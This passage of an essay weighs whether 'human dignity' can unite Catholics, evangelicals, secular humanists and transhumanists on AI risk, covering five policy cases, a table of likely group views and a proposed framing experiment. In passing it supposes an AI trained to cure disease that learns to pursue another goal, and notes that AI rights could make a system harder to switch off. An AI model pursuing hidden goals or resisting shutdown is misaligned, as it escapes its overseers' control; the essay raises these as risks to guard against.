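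Macklin could reply that if people use "dignity" to mean moral status, they might as well say "respect for persons". Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, tests this reply with the British legal cases of Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three infants with devastating brain damage. The courts allowed doctors to withdraw life support so that the children could die with dignity. The infants could not make decisions, so respect for autonomy cannot explain why it mattered how doctors treated them.

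Ryan argues that treating someone with dignity means giving proper weight to the morally important facts about them, such as their vulnerability, and acting accordingly. The concept is therefore useful even where autonomy is absent. But her account doesn't determine which facts are important, and Ryan leaves that to people's wider moral commitments and to established practice. She also concedes that continued treatment might have upheld the infants' dignity on some accounts of the term, so the parents' supporters and the judges could both have appealed to dignity.

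Other defenders define dignity more precisely. According to Ryan, the philosopher Suzy Killmister defines it as the capacity to uphold one's principles, which is clear but excludes infants. *Human dignity and ontological foundations* follows Thomas Aquinas and bases dignity on human nature, which includes infants but requires readers to accept a metaphysical theory. A coalition has the same difficulty, because Macklin's objection applies if its members keep the meaning vague, and some of them will have to leave if they make it precise.

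Pinker also suspects that "dignity" is a cover for Catholic doctrine. By his account, 15 of the report's 21 non-staff contributors either campaigned for religion in public life or worked for Christian institutions. He adds that the word appears more than 100 times in the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching. The Catholic magazine Commonweal replied by quoting Pinker's admission that nobody can judge an argument by the motives or affiliations of the people who make it.

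That is a good logical answer to the charge, but the suspicion still matters politically, because a secular scientist who signs a statement on AI and human dignity may later find her name in a campaign against embryo research. Organisers could reassure her by stating which policies the signatories support and which questions they have left open.

### Five cases

The agreement is strongest on extinction caused by uncontrolled AI. Such a disaster would kill the people who bear God's image, violate everyone's right to live their own life, end a transhumanist's hope of living for centuries and ruin the plans of the company that caused it. Nobody needs a theory of dignity to oppose this, although someone who believes God controls history may doubt that it could happen.

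Deliberate replacement by machines is more divisive, because a few people would welcome it. Jones reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton is open to a "successor species" taking humanity's place. Jones also writes that the investor Peter Thiel recently seemed unsure whether he wanted the human race to endure. Thiel did go on to answer yes in the interview. He is a professed Christian, so religion does not always predict which side of this question a person will find easy to take.

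Catholics and evangelicals can reject the replacement of humans by machines outright. Secular humanists would reject it if anyone were killed or forced, but some might see nothing wrong with it if it were peaceful and voluntary. Transhumanists disagree among themselves. Those who want to become posthuman hope to survive the change, and may not be comforted if a machine enjoys the future instead.

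A brain implant for paralysis divides people much less. The Washington Stand's *The Next Temptation* (2026), a conservative Christian commentary, discusses a Chinese implant called NEO, approved for certain paralysed patients in June 2026, and similar devices from Elon Musk's Neuralink. The writer treats them as a step towards merging AI with the human brain. Leo's position is easier to reconcile with the implant because he welcomes technology that relieves suffering. Most members of the coalition could accept the implant as medicine but disagree about giving the same device to a healthy person who wants a better memory.

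The coalition breaks down over life extension and embryo selection. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026), the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot said that paragraph 117 made him think of companies that create many embryos by IVF and use AI to screen them. The companies look for signs of disease and for traits such as height and intelligence. For a Catholic who believes that each embryo has full human dignity, discarding the embryos not chosen is a grave wrong. A secular humanist who doesn't think an embryo is a person may see the selection as just a sensible way to avoid a terrible illness. Habermas's objection applies less directly here, because the parents choose among embryos rather than edit their genes.

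Religious people also disagree about extending life. Pinker writes that Leon Kass, the first head of Bush's bioethics council, was frustrated that rabbis he consulted could not see what was so terrible about it. A few conversations don't establish what Jews think, but they show that not all believers share Leo's praise of human limits.

The secular argument for human dignity can turn into an argument for AI rights. If a machine ever became a person with purposes of its own, Kant's rule would forbid its owners from using it merely as a means. Bostrom wants legal rights for all who need them, "flesh or silicon". Someone who bases dignity on the image of God will usually still rank humans above machines. A right to life would also make an AI system harder to switch off, so a transhumanist who worries about AI risk might want engineers to avoid creating a system that would have this right.

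The table shows what four kinds of people would tend to say. The entries come from published arguments and from each group's general commitments, not from polls.

| Case | Catholic | Evangelical | Secular humanist | Transhumanist worried about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by uncontrolled AI | Prevent it | Prevent it, though some trust that God will not allow it | Prevent it | Prevent it, as a top priority |
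| Deliberate replacement by machines | Never | Never | Not by force; views differ on a free choice | Not by force; some would accept worthy successors |
| Brain implant for paralysis | Yes, as healing | Usually yes; some fear what comes next | Yes | Yes, and for healthy people too |
| Radical life extension or embryo selection | Wary of trying to escape death; no to selecting embryos | Wary of both; divided over IVF | Often yes to avoiding disease; divided over other traits | Yes, if people choose freely |
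| Rights for AI systems | No equal standing with humans | No equal standing with humans | Only if an AI is a person | Yes in principle, with limits for safety |

People within each group disagree. Many Catholics disagree with their church about reproduction, and Pew found them split over gene editing. Evangelicals have no central authority to settle such questions. Some secular humanists share Habermas's doubts about designing children, while others, like Pinker, think people should be free to use the technology. Transhumanists range from those who want to halt AI development to those who want it to proceed as fast as possible.

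### Why attacking transhumanism can misfire

Some of the earliest warnings about uncontrolled AI came from transhumanists. Bostrom defended posthumans and called for safety before launch in the same paper, and he thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky for comments on it. Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, says "you know it's a big deal" when the Vatican and Silicon Valley's atheist "rationalists" worry about the same thing.

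In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres describes the quarrel between people who fear AI and those who want to build it quickly as a family dispute between people who "share most everything else". If so, a sermon against transhumanism could offend many of the researchers who agree with the preacher about the danger. They might also find the description unfair. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* says all seven TESCREAL movements believe that powerful people must face no barriers to remaking the world, but researchers who campaign for strict AI laws want such barriers.

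The Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy argued in October 2026 that the Church has many allies at the AI labs. This contrasts with the claim in Truthdig that transhumanism is "everywhere" in Silicon Valley. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers to find out who is right.

Camosy's claim fits some recent reporting. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes ordinary technology workers embracing Christianity and meeting at faith events. It doesn't show that these workers are a large share of the industry or that they work on the most powerful systems. Someone can also share the Church's respect for humanity without being religious.

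Even accurate criticism of transhumanism leaves out much of the danger from AI, because it covers only disasters caused by bad aims. A company where everyone shares the pope's view of humanity could still lose control of its AI. It might train a system to cure diseases and discover too late that the system had learned to pursue something else. A congregation that had heard only about transhumanists might think that hiring better people would solve the problem.

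Aims can still affect how much risk a developer accepts. Suppose a developer considers human extinction 99 times as bad as success would be good. If she weighs risks by expected value, she should accept a risk of up to 1% (1 in 1 + 99). Another developer thinks machine successors would make up for about half of the loss, so he counts extinction as only 49 times as bad and accepts up to 2% (1 in 1 + 49), twice her limit. But if the true risk is 20% and both estimate it at 0.5%, both will go ahead, and the first developer's greater concern for humanity will make no difference.

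As with hubris messages, a speaker could avoid both problems by criticizing the reckless act: "We may disagree about how far medicine should change us, but no company has the right to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it." A Catholic and a transhumanist could both accept this, and it applies to a careless developer as well as to one who wants to replace humanity. If the speaker also wants to argue against deliberate replacement, a separate argument that names people who actually support it would be clearer.

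### Whether dignity wording appeals to both sides

There is very little evidence on whether the word "dignity" persuades both believers and nonbelievers. The word "dehumanizing" did well with liberals and conservatives in the August 2026 dial tests, but Engagious did not compare believers with nonbelievers. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 61% of Americans accepted a statement that did not mention dignity, although some coverage suggested it did.

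Prominent people outside the Church have praised the encyclical. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reports that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release. But they were endorsing a long document by a famous author, and Gates may have liked its passages on work or regulation without thinking much about dignity.

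Other faith leaders also use the word "dignity". According to Jones, Elder Gerrit Gong of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has called for faiths to work together on AI, in a speech with "human dignity" in its title. The word's popularity among leaders is a reason to test its effect on their followers, since leaders of different faiths may choose it because it lets them sign the same statement.

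A trial could present the same demand for safety tests with one of three reasons: that every person has dignity, that every person has a right to decide their own future, or that every person bears God's image. If dignity is common ground, that version should persuade believers about as well as the one about God's image, and nonbelievers about as well as the one about deciding their own future. Detecting a 4-point difference between two versions within each group would take about 14,700 people, half of them believers.

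The researchers should then ask everyone about brain implants, embryo selection and rights for AI. The word "dignity" might raise support for safety tests but also turn believers against implants for paralysed patients, and campaigners would want to know that before using the word.
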